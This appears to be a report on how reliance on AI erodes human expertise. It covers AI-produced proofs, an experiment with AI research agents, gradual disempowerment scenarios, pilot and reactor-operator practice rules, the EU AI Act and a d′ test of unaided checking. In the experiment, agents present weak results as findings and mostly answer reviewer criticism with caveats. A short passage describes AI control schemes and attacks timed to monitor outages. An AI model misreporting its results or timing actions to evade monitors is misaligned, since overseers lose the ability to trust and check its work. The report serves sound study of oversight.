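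Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. For one step, the paper claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest theorem in the Lean code needs five and therefore proves less. For another, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. The researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The main result therefore probably holds, but mathematicians who want to learn from the written version still have to check it themselves.

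Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. Their claim is about handling every possible text, so it doesn't rule out reliable translation of most ordinary ones.

A Lean proof doesn't show whether a result is worth having, either. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. Later that month, OpenAI said its model had proved part of another famous problem, Yang–Mills, in 1,147 pages. OpenAI is withholding the proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, and they want to be convinced it is correct before releasing it.

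Most offices have nothing as powerful as the proof checker Lean. Software can check that accounts balance or that code passes its tests, and engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its specification, but people have to decide what the specification should be. No formal statement captures whether a contract protects the client, so a lawyer who has lost the skill to judge that can't use a proof checker instead.

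### Research without a proof checker

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research of this less formal kind. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for a top conference, with $3,000 in AI model credit, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers who had written the original paper then graded the agent's paper.

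The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small datasets, either hand-picked or made up, and had presented weak negative results as real findings. Both had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

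The AI reviewers in the experiment did better than the AI researchers. The agents had to submit their drafts to their own AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This is some evidence that AI can check research it cannot yet do well, but it is incomplete because a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about these two papers. A fairer test would also give the AI reviewers the original authors' papers, to see whether they accept good work.

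Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Newer models might do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

The experiment somewhat supports the idea that people can leave the engineering to AI and move on to higher-level skills, since the agents' weakness was their judgement about research. But the researchers who ran it could judge the papers in such detail because they had spent months on the same questions themselves. Researchers who had only delegated such projects might have missed what was wrong, though the experiment can't show whether they would.

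According to Gan and Gan's summary, Mitchell and colleagues argue that deploying agents can undermine the cognitive abilities people need to oversee them. An agent works through most of a task by itself, so its supervisor gets little practice at solving the problem. The approval fatigue described earlier may also keep the supervisor from looking closely at the result. If this is right, moving people from doing the work to supervising it doesn't preserve their skills, and supervision would gradually get worse even if nobody made a bad decision about whom to put in charge. Mitchell and colleagues don't treat this decline as inevitable, since they discuss ways to design agents and organise work that would help people keep these abilities.

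The radiation planners described earlier did get less practice, but nobody tested whether they became worse at checking plans.

### When a reliable tool still needs a fallback

The best argument for doing without a fallback comes from the model described earlier, in which the organisation with the best checker keeps the least skill but misses the fewest errors overall. That is a good trade-off for a marketing team, which can wait a day if its AI editor stops working, but a worse one for a hospital, which can't stop treating patients. Even a team that can wait needs some other way to discover that its tool has failed silently. A second tool could do this, as long as the same fault would not affect both.

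Average reliability is also a poor guide when errors are deliberate. Researchers in *AI control* study how to safely use a capable AI that may be trying to do harm. In some of their schemes, a weaker but trusted AI selects the capable AI's most suspicious outputs for people to audit. Gan and Gan point out that these schemes assume the auditors will recognise an attack when they see one. If the auditors lose that skill, the schemes become less safe, even if the trusted AI and the number of audits stay the same.

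An attacker could also wait until the automated checker was down. With the figures from Gan and Gan's model, an organisation would need 6.3 times as much trained skill as the one with the middle checker has to catch 99% of attempts during an outage while wrongly flagging 5% of sound work. Few organisations would pay for that much practice. For a target this strict, Gan and Gan expect organisations to rely more on other protections, such as a second checker.

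## Long-run consequences for society

If many organisations simultaneously lose the ability to work without AI, the effects could reach people who never chose to rely on it. Nobody has observed this yet, so this section relies on scenarios and arguments. Some scenarios deserve more weight than others because their assumptions are more plausible or fit more of what has happened so far.

### From Butler and Forster to "enfeeblement"

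*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) recounts the Victorian writer Samuel Butler's suggestion that machines might treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them to exist. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), it is people who depend on a machine. They live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food and conversation, and nobody alive understands the whole of it. Eventually the system that repairs the Machine needs repair itself. People complain about the faults, then get used to them, and die when the Machine stops.

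AI safety researchers call this kind of decline *enfeeblement*. In *Human Compatible* (2019), which cites Forster, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that civilisation has lasted only because each generation taught the next what it knew, and that people would have less reason to learn once machines could run everything. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika included enfeeblement in their 2022 list of ways AI could lead to catastrophe. In their version, people delegate so many important functions that they lose the know-how to govern themselves.

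### Many organisations failing together

Forster imagined a single Machine. Organisations today can choose between several AI suppliers, but many may choose the same one. Suppose 100 accounting firms each lose their AI on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about one firm is without AI on an average day, and it can send urgent work to a competitor. If all 100 use the same service, they lose it on the same days and all need help at once. The consultants who helped AccComp probably could not have helped 100 firms in the same month.

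Firms would come to rely on one AI service, or on several that run on the same cloud. Because outages would be rare, firms would let their staff's skills decline. When an outage did happen, urgent work would stop, and the competitors and consultants who could normally step in would be unable to work too.

AI suppliers have already failed at the same time. In November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services (*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, 2026). On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Microsoft's Azure cloud also had problems that morning, but a shared cause was only speculation, according to RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026).

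The research firm Ookla counted the days on which an AI service drew more than ten times its median number of complaints. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot had 6 such days between them in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Some of the increase may only reflect user growth, because Ookla used one median for the whole period. Its lead analyst told Broadband Breakfast that AI is a "deeper single point of failure" than the cloud alone, since a firm using AI takes on the risks of both.

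These figures measure interruptions and can't show whether anyone had lost skill. The closest thing to a test came when Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' work on GitHub, and an improvement among the less experienced. But ChatGPT had been available for only four months, so few people could have lost much skill by then.

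A shared outage does serious harm only if it lasts longer than the work can wait, and most outages have been short. A shared error could last much longer. If an AI used by 100 firms misread a new tax rule, all of them would make the same mistake, and comparing their accounts would not reveal it. Early signs would be unrelated firms correcting the same mistake, or urgent work stopping completely during an outage at firms that had done that work by hand in earlier outages.

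### Regulators, courts and auditors without independent judgement

A regulator can keep its legal powers but lose the expertise to use them. For example, a bank might use AI to write a 2,000-page analysis of its risks. The regulator's staff couldn't read it in time, so they would have an AI summarise it and look for problems. The regulator would then need fewer specialists, and those who stayed would do less analysis themselves. Some years later, nobody on the staff would be able to rebuild the bank's figures or identify its most important assumption. The regulator would have to accept the bank's account or reject it without good reasons. Auditors could be in the same position, and so could judges if the expert witnesses they rely on had also lost the skill.

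*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a scenario, set around 2049, in which the loss of human judgement could become self-reinforcing. In the scenario, institutions bypass human judgement because it is slow and expensive. People then get less practice at judging, which makes bypassing them seem even more sensible. They keep their votes and formal authority but can no longer contest the AI's decisions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect politicians to depend increasingly on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is.

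In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson sees no harm in this if the AI is trustworthy. He thinks giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests could solve many problems of oversight. A regulator could also use an AI from a different supplier than the bank's. The two AIs might share some errors, but the regulator's would have no reason to favour the bank.

The scenario therefore depends on regulators having no independent source of expertise, human or artificial. One sign of it would be that regulators still asked whether a bank had followed the right procedure but stopped disputing its figures and assumptions. Disputes could also become rarer because submissions had improved, so the sign would be more convincing if whistleblowers or rivals kept exposing faults that the regulator had missed.

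### Slower production of new knowledge

AI is speeding up the production of results in at least one field, mathematics, as OpenAI's 722 manuscripts show. A slowdown would have to come from difficulty telling which results are right and worth building on.

Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) warn in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* that researchers may face so many AI-generated hypotheses and analyses that they gradually start approving them without real scrutiny. Junior researchers would then get less practice at finding flaws, and later work would build on uncaught mistakes. Denton and colleagues say that people who use AI tend to converge on common ideas, so a field might also explore fewer unusual ones. If people stopped contributing to shared knowledge, as in the model of knowledge collapse, later researchers would have less to build on.

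Suppose a field produces 1,000 results a year, 100 of them wrong, and experts check them all and find 80 of the errors. With AI, the field produces 5,000 results, 500 of them wrong, but the experts still have time to check only 1,000 and again find 80 errors. The number of correct results rises from 900 to 4,500, but after the known errors are removed, the share of results that are wrong rises from about 2% to 8.5%. A mathematician might accept that in exchange for the new theorems, but a doctor choosing a treatment might not.

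All this assumes that AI stays worse than experts at judging research. The AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment give some reason to doubt this. Better signs of such a slowdown would be a falling share of results that other researchers confirm or use, together with errors that take longer to surface, since publication counts would not reveal it.

### Bargaining power moving to AI suppliers

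How much a firm will pay for AI depends on what the firm could produce without it. In the example below, a firm produced work worth 60 before AI and can produce work worth 100 with it. The firm and its AI supplier split the gain equally.

| Hypothetical | Skills intact | Skills fading | Skills gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the firm's work without AI | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Gain from using AI | 40 | 80 | 100 |
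| Price of the AI | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| What the firm keeps | 80 | 60 | 50 |

The AI is equally good in all three columns, but its price more than doubles as the firm's skills disappear. In the last column the firm is worse off than before it had AI, yet it keeps paying because it can no longer produce anything without the AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) makes the same point about humanity and AI. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which can be less than it had before the two sides met.

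Competition limits the effect. If a rival sold an equally good AI for 10, the firm would not pay more than that, however little its staff could do without it. The scenario therefore requires few suppliers or high switching costs. Denton and colleagues suggest that customers could get locked in as AI raises expectations about how fast people should work, which turns it from an optional tool into a necessity.

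Suppliers can also change the product. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic dropped a policy that covertly limited the use of its new model for AI research, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Anthropic did so a day after releasing the model, so its customers evidently had some power. Customers who could no longer recognise good research help would find it harder to object to such a limit.

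A price rise alone would not confirm this scenario, because suppliers also charge more for better models. It would be a clearer sign if firms whose staff can still work without AI negotiated lower prices than similar firms whose staff can't.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Kulveit and colleagues connect these developments by arguing that governments, economies and cultures serve people partly because they need them. A government that lives on taxes needs citizens who earn money, and a firm needs workers and customers. This gives people influence in addition to their votes and purchases. If AI supplies the labour and the thinking, institutions have less reason to look after people. Losing influence in one area then leads to losing it in others, because economic power affects politics and culture. People could permanently lose control without any AI trying to seize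 it. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* notes that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had already described humanity "going out with a whimper" in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*.

On this argument, people could lose influence even if they kept their expertise, because a skilled lawyer has little influence if nobody needs her work. But losing expertise could speed up the process and make it harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and institutions stop investing in human abilities because they expect AI to replace them. A skill could then disappear before AI is able to take over. People who have lost their skills are also less able to challenge officials who rely on AI, or to work without AI themselves.

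Mohseni turns part of the argument into a model in which people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. People need some share to be as well off as they were before AI, and some share to keep supplying what the AI needs. If the AI doesn't care about people, both sides can gain from trade only if:

θ < 1 − m

Here θ is the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without people, and m is the larger of the two shares. If m is a quarter, people can do better than before AI only while the AI would lose more than a quarter of its productivity without them. Once it would lose less than that, people can do better only if they are able to seriously harm the AI or if it cares about them. Mohseni assumes that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable, but acknowledges that this might not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing. If AI remains a tool, people will be bargaining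 with those who control it.

This last possibility is close to Davidson's main objection. He expects that even if AI did all the work, the income would go to the owners of capital, and that governments could tax any AI that earned wages. As long as AI does what its owners want, he can't see how the heads of leading states and AI companies would lose power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite such AI is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But most people own little capital, so they could lose their influence even if he is right.

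David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that ownership is enough protection. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he pointed out that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. The analogy is imperfect because that wealth went to other people. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz also expects the problem to remain even if AI does what its users and developers want, because people would voluntarily give it more and more power.

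Another reply is that people will resist. *How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out organised opposition. He thinks such a society would face major conflict, and that trends could stall or reverse. Davidson adds that people have time to understand a gradual problem and respond to it, with AI's help.

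This is a good objection to scenarios in which people passively accept mass unemployment or the loss of their rights. It is less convincing for loss of skill, because people may not notice it, as happened at AccComp. People who had lost the skill would also find it harder to judge whether the AI's help was any good.

### The favourable scenario

Many people can't afford a lawyer, an accountant or a specialist doctor, so for them AI would replace guesswork rather than expert advice. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 people a year need a legal question answered. Before AI, 200 of them hire lawyers, who are wrong 5% of the time, and the other 800 guess and are wrong half the time. The town gets 410 wrong answers a year.

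If everyone in the town uses an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, they get 100 wrong answers in total. If the lawyers also lose their skills completely, and everyone has to guess during the 5% of the year when the AI is down, the total rises to only 120. The 200 people who used to hire lawyers get 24 wrong answers instead of 10, but everyone else gets far fewer than before.

The town could do better still by keeping a few lawyers practised at working without AI for cases that can't wait. In this scenario, hospitals and the teams that maintain critical software pay for unaided practice with money that AI saves them, and most other people stop maintaining the skill. Gan and Gan's model suggests this can be affordable. Davidson goes further and argues that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand control to AI that shares people's goals, given how selfish and incompetent people can be.

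The earlier evidence partly supports this scenario. Less experienced support agents gained the most from AI, and GPT-4 alone diagnosed written cases better than doctors did. But the agents had been trained for the job, and someone had already selected the relevant facts for the written cases. A member of the public might leave out a crucial fact and be unable to tell that the answer is wrong.

The scenario also assumes that somebody identifies the critical skills and pays to maintain them before they disappear. One early sign that it was coming true would be better outcomes among people who previously had no expert help, such as fewer missed diagnoses or wrongly refused benefits. Another would be hospitals continuing to pay for staff to practice without AI when money is short. Even then, the town could have fewer errors overall and still suffer badly in a rare outage lasting months.

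### Who would bear the loss

Senior experts might lose little, and could even earn more if their skills became scarce. Early-career workers would lose the junior tasks that used to provide pay and training. Some would have to pay for practice themselves, which would favour those with savings. Later, employers might hold them responsible for AI errors they had never learned to recognise. Avoiding AI would not be a safe choice either, because workers would also lose if they spent years learning a skill that AI then made worthless.

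Small organisations could gain the most from cheap expert help from AI but would find it hardest to keep a reserve of staff who can work without it. Two such specialists make up 0.2% of the staff at a firm of 1,000 people and 20% at a firm of ten. Small firms could share specialists, but this would not work well if an outage hit all the firms at once. Rohde cites research by DORA, which studies how software teams perform, suggesting that AI amplifies an organisation's existing practices. If so, well-run firms would benefit more than those already struggling to check their work.

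Countries that import AI also risk having another government cut off their access. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to it and a related model, Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026). Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, and both models later returned (*Fable's Return and Fallout*).

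American customers lost access too, so in practice the order did not single out importers. But American voters can at least try to change their government's policy. The law firm Steptoe concluded that nothing critical should depend on a single model. A country could do this by running open-weight models on its own computers, which no foreign government could switch off. It would still need people who could tell when those models were wrong. Poorer countries with few experts have the most to gain from AI advice, but if it discourages them from training their own, they may never build up a reserve of people who can work without AI.

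### What could be reversed, and how quickly

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls people's loss of influence permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain it. Skilled people are one such way, so it matters how long it takes to replace them.

| What has been lost | Time needed to restore it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Skills that staff once had | Perhaps a few years | AccComp's recovery, which took about two years |
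| A regulator's specialists | A few years, if the profession still has people to hire | Inference, with no documented case |
| Experts whom a profession failed to train | Ten years for the first, decades for the full number | The earlier calculation for a profession that halves its intake |
| Tacit knowledge whose last holders have retired | A generation or more | Research on nuclear weapons engineers |
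| People's influence over institutions | Unknown | Historical analogies |

AccComp is a single case, and nobody has measured how quickly professionals relearn a skill after years of using generative AI. Most losses in the first row would be an inconvenience if relearning took months, but if it took as long as the original training, many firms would fail before their staff recovered their skills.

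Recovering the old skills may also not be enough to go back to working without AI. Suppose a firm's ten accountants served 100 clients before AI and now serve 200 with it. Even if all ten regained their full skill, they could serve only half of those clients without AI. The firm would have to hire ten more accountants or drop 100 clients, and if every firm had grown in the same way, there would be no spare accountants to hire.

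Lost skills take longest to recover when nobody is left to teach them to the next generation. A profession that resumes training while its experts are still working can recover as fast as it can train people. Once those experts have retired, newcomers have only written records to learn from.

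## Rules on human skill in aviation, nuclear power and AI law

Airlines and nuclear plants automated much of their work long before generative AI existed, so their regulators have had decades to decide how people should stay ready to take over. In the United States, airline pilots and reactor operators must have practised recently and pass regular tests. The European Union's AI Act requires competent people to oversee some uses of AI, but it doesn't specify how they should stay competent.

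### Flying by hand and thinking by hand

Some flying skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which researchers trained pilots to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still handle the controls well but had become much worse at skills such as recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

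Casner and colleagues tested whether the same happens to pilots who keep flying but leave most of the work to automation. They had 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, use a simulator with and without various automated systems. A copilot carried out orders but offered no advice.

The 16 pilots still flew well by hand. They strayed off course in only one of 48 cases while approaching the airport area with the autopilot off and without the display that normally shows how to move the controls. Only two said they ever practised this way.

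The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the computer that normally follows the route for them. Nearly all could still operate the older equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point where they had to break off the landing, six then failed to fly the correct heading, and three descended below the lowest permitted altitude. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers describe.

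Casner and colleagues also made some of the instruments give false readings and secretly disabled the warnings that would have alerted the pilots.

| Faulty instrument | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | Went off altitude or heading, or nearly stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
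| All airspeed readings | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, but many still followed the false reading. When the airspeed readings failed, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Similarly, a reviewer might sense that something is wrong with an AI's work but fail to find the problem or act on it in time.

The study has no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can't show how much they had declined. Eleven flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but none practised navigating the old way, so uneven practice may explain part of the difference between their skills. The 1971 study is better evidence that thinking skills fade faster, because all of its pilots stopped practising everything. Lawyers and accountants rely almost entirely on thinking skills, so the pilots' retention of manual skills offers them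 little reassurance.

Pilots whose minds wandered more while they flew also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, though weaker pilots may have been less attentive to begin with. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots might keep their thinking skills by actively following what the automation does, but they doubt whether people can stay focused on a system that rarely fails.

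In a later study reported by Gan and Gan, Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. A long career is therefore weak evidence that someone can still do the job unaided. But the pilots with more recent practice may have differed in other ways, such as the routes they flew.

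### The FAA's advice and the missing records

In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more, in training and on ordinary flights. It reasoned that constant use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Later that year, a working group from government and industry also recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise.

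Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, found that the agency had no process to ensure that pilots who trained to use automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. According to Gan and Gan, the Inspector General also concluded that the FAA was poorly placed to tell how often pilots flew by hand. The FAA therefore had no good way of knowing whether its advice had worked.

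Since March 2019, a rule the FAA issued in 2013 has required airlines to train pilots in a simulator to handle several difficult situations by hand. One of them is unreliable airspeed, the fault that nearly caused 15 of Casner's 16 pilots to stall. In 2022 the FAA published *Flightpath Management*, a circular that recommends regular manual flying, but airlines do not have to follow it.

### How much practice the rules require

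To fly passengers, a US airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. A short-haul pilot can do this in a couple of days. The rule covers little of the navigation and fault-finding that pilots in Casner's study found hardest, although airline pilots also take regular proficiency checks.

Outside the airlines, the rules for pilots take more account of how skills fade. Casner and colleagues note that a pilot flying by sight, without passengers, can go almost two years without practice. The limit is six months for flying by instruments, which demands more thinking. *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, which describes an experiment on how people learn and lose manual flying skills, argues that setting scientifically grounded standards for how much pilots should practise them still requires more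 research.

The rules for reactor operators are more detailed. Under *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (2026) in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, as in force in July 2026, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to stay active. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11% of a full-time job. The operator must hold a position that requires a licence and be responsible for its duties, so watching a colleague does not count.

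Operators who fall short must complete at least 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant, before they resume work. The minimum is the same whether someone has missed one quarter or several, so it does not depend on how much skill the person has lost. Operators of research and other non-power reactors need only four hours a quarter, and six supervised hours after a lapse.

Every operator must also pass an operating test each year and a written examination in each training cycle, which lasts at most two years. The regulations list 27 operations and emergencies to practise. Operators must practise 12 of them every year, including starting the reactor and dealing with a loss of coolant or electrical power. Every two years, they must also practise dealing with failed nuclear instruments and a malfunction in an automatic control system. A plant can replace this list with its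 own programme if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it.

These rules may soon change. The NRC is revising its rules for operators, according to its *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026). The revision is part of a broader package that the NRC expected to publish in final form on 31 March 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (Hale, 2026) reports that the NRC's September proposal would add flexibility in licensing control-room staff. That could mean anything from simpler paperwork to less required practice, and Hale's summary does not mention the minimum number of shifts or the annual test.

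### Why other professions can't simply copy these rules

Pilots and reactor operators hold personal licences, so a regulator can stop anyone who is out of practice from working. A reactor operator's licence covers a particular facility and lasts six years, or until the operator leaves their employer. Most programmers have no licence, so only their employer can insist that they stay in practice.

Simulators let people practise emergencies without endangering anyone. A reactor simulator has to respond as the real plant would, and its owner must keep testing it and correct any differences. Realistic practice can be much cheaper for knowledge workers. An accounting firm could give its staff an old set of accounts with a known error, and a software team could break a copy of its own system.

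After a plane crash, investigators can often work out which skill was missing, and regulators can then add it to the training. But a flawed contract may never cause a dispute, in which case nobody learns what the lawyer missed. Engineers also know many of the ways a particular reactor can fail, while lawyers would find it harder to agree on 27 mistakes that every colleague should be able to catch.

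The table gives a rough comparison of four other professions.

| Profession | Personal licence | Realistic practice | Outside investigation of failures | Agreed list of emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Yes | For some procedures | Some serious incidents | In some specialities |
| Law | Yes | Mock cases and old files | Mostly through complaints and lawsuits | No |
| Finance | For some roles, such as auditors | Old accounts and market data | Some large failures | Crisis scenarios for banks, rarely for individual staff |
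| Software | Usually not | Copies of real systems | Rare | Within some firms |

Medicine comes closest to aviation. Hospitals that track colonoscopists' detection rates, for example, could report procedures with and without AI separately. Software teams have the best opportunities to practise without AI but usually have no regulator to require it. In law, a professional body could make unaided practice a condition of the licence but would struggle to agree on what lawyers should practise.

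A binding rule also makes every firm pay for practice, so none loses business to the others by doing so. Without one, an accounting firm that keeps some work free of AI may lose clients to a faster competitor. Firms outside the profession or the country could still undercut those bound by the rule.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can do so effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

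Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work. It also does not specify how to verify that they could manage while part of the system is unavailable.

Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applications and asks an officer with 20 years' experience to oversee it. She learns how the system works and has the authority to overrule it, so the bank meets its duty under the Act at first. Over the next five years she approves thousands of scores but assesses no applications from scratch. If she can no longer recognise a bad score, the bank may be breaking the law, because it must assign oversight to someone competent. But the Act does not specify a test that would reveal the problem, so the bank and its regulator may both believe she is still competent.

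A rule modelled on the one for reactor operators could require her to decide a certain number of applications each quarter before seeing the AI's score. It could also require a yearly test with errors planted in some of the applications. The EU could add details like these through guidance or technical standards without changing the duty itself.

The Act would still not cover most of the work discussed so far. Its high-risk category includes uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not most contract drafting, bookkeeping or programming. The Act would probably not have required an overseer for the program AccComp's accountants used, even if it had been an AI system.

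The duties for high-risk systems were also delayed by an amending law that took effect in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. By December 2027, ChatGPT will have been available for five years, and some overseers may already have lost skills that nobody measured. Employers could use the delay to record how well their staff work without AI, but the Act doesn't require it.

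Professional guidance could be more specific. Pedersen and colleagues mention that the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recently published a curriculum for using AI safely and effectively. Teaching doctors about AI's mistakes is useful, but the physicians who were misled by wrong advice had already received AI training. To protect unaided skill, a curriculum would also have to set a minimum number of procedures without AI or a standard that doctors must meet without it. Pedersen and colleagues do not report that the European curriculum does either. Gan and Gan cite a 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues that defines the roles and processes of human oversight, but such arrangements rely on the overseers keeping their skills.

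### Counting practice and testing skill

Practice is easy to count. An employer can record how many shifts someone worked or contracts they reviewed without AI, and an inspector can check the records. The study of 126 pilots suggests that recent practice is a reasonable guide to skill.

Whether practice helps depends on what people practise, though. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said they had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, but they handled the faulty instruments no better than the others. The researchers suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar failures. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but a rule that counted training sessions would have treated these seven as better prepared when the test showed no sign that they were.

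People may also practise with some of the automation still on. Many of the pilots switched off the autopilot but kept the display that showed them how to move the controls. Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to maintain the pilots' instrument-reading skills. A programmer who turned off an AI agent but let another tool suggest each line of code might have the same problem. A reactor operator can also work 60 hours in a quarter when nothing unusual happens.

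A test can reveal these problems because it measures what a person can do. It can also show who needs more practice and who could manage with less. But people may prepare for a test they know is coming, and handling a few familiar emergencies well doesn't guarantee that they would handle others well. Whoever runs the test can also have a conflict of interest. Reactor operators' employers normally run the yearly tests themselves under an NRC-approved programme, although the NRC can choose to run them instead.

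Skills can also fade between tests. If skill fell by 2% a month without practice, someone who only just passed would be about 22% below the pass mark a year later. The regulator would have to set the pass mark about 27% above what the job requires, test people more often or make them practise between tests. Reactor operators have to do both, which makes sense because practice slows the loss and tests show whether the practice is working.

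Even the nuclear rules do not directly set a target like Gan and Gan's for the share of errors that people must catch during an outage. With such a target, a regulator could judge whether 60 hours a quarter is too little or more than necessary.

A profession that has a good test of skill should rely on it more than on counting how much people practice. AccComp held training sessions but never tested its staff, so it missed their loss of skill. Where no good test exists yet, as in much of law, a sensible start is to require a minimum amount of work without AI. This would at least give people practice, and the records would show who had stopped working without AI.

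## Tests that could reveal the loss early

A firm can test whether its employees can still check work without AI by switching the AI off and giving them work that contains known errors. Asking them is not enough, because people can be much too confident in their answers, as Hümmer and colleagues found with their hardest problems. Gan and Gan propose a protocol for testing people that uses standard statistics, but they do not claim it has been validated.

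### Measuring verification capacity

The protocol has five steps:

1. *Name the error.* For a law firm, this might be a missing clause in a contract.
2. *Remove the checker.* Reviewers keep whatever they would still have in a real outage, such as reference books, but lose the AI.
3. *Use unseen cases with known answers.* The cases should resemble those an outage would bring. If the AI fails because the work has changed, people will face unfamiliar cases, so a test based on last year's routine files would be too easy.
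4. *Record false alarms as well as misses.*
5. *Compute d′.*

Someone has to know the right answers to a test, so a firm should build up its test cases while it still has experts. Planting errors in work that experts have already verified makes the answers easier to establish, because whoever plants an error knows where it is.

The sensitivity index is:

d′ = z(share of errors found) − z(false-alarm rate)

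The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose reviewers find 50% of the errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound work. Since z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645, their d′, the first value minus the second, is 1.645. To find 90% of the errors at the same false-alarm rate, they would need a d′ of 2.926.

The index, d′, can reveal a decline that the share of errors found would hide. If the reviewers later find 60% of the errors but wrongly flag 10% of sound work, their d′ has fallen to 1.535, and they find more errors only because they flag more work overall. The index does not measure speed, so the firm should also record whether reviewers find errors in time.

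### How small a decline a test can show

Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures a d′ of 1.645 with a standard error of about 0.25. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases. A reviewer with an underlying false-alarm rate of 5% will wrongly flag about five of them, but three or eight would not be unusual. If the reviewer catches half of the faulty cases, three false alarms give a d′ of 1.88 and eight give 1.41.

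A firm with more time for testing should therefore add sound cases first. Another 300 sound cases would reduce the standard error to 0.16, compared with 0.22 for another 300 faulty cases.

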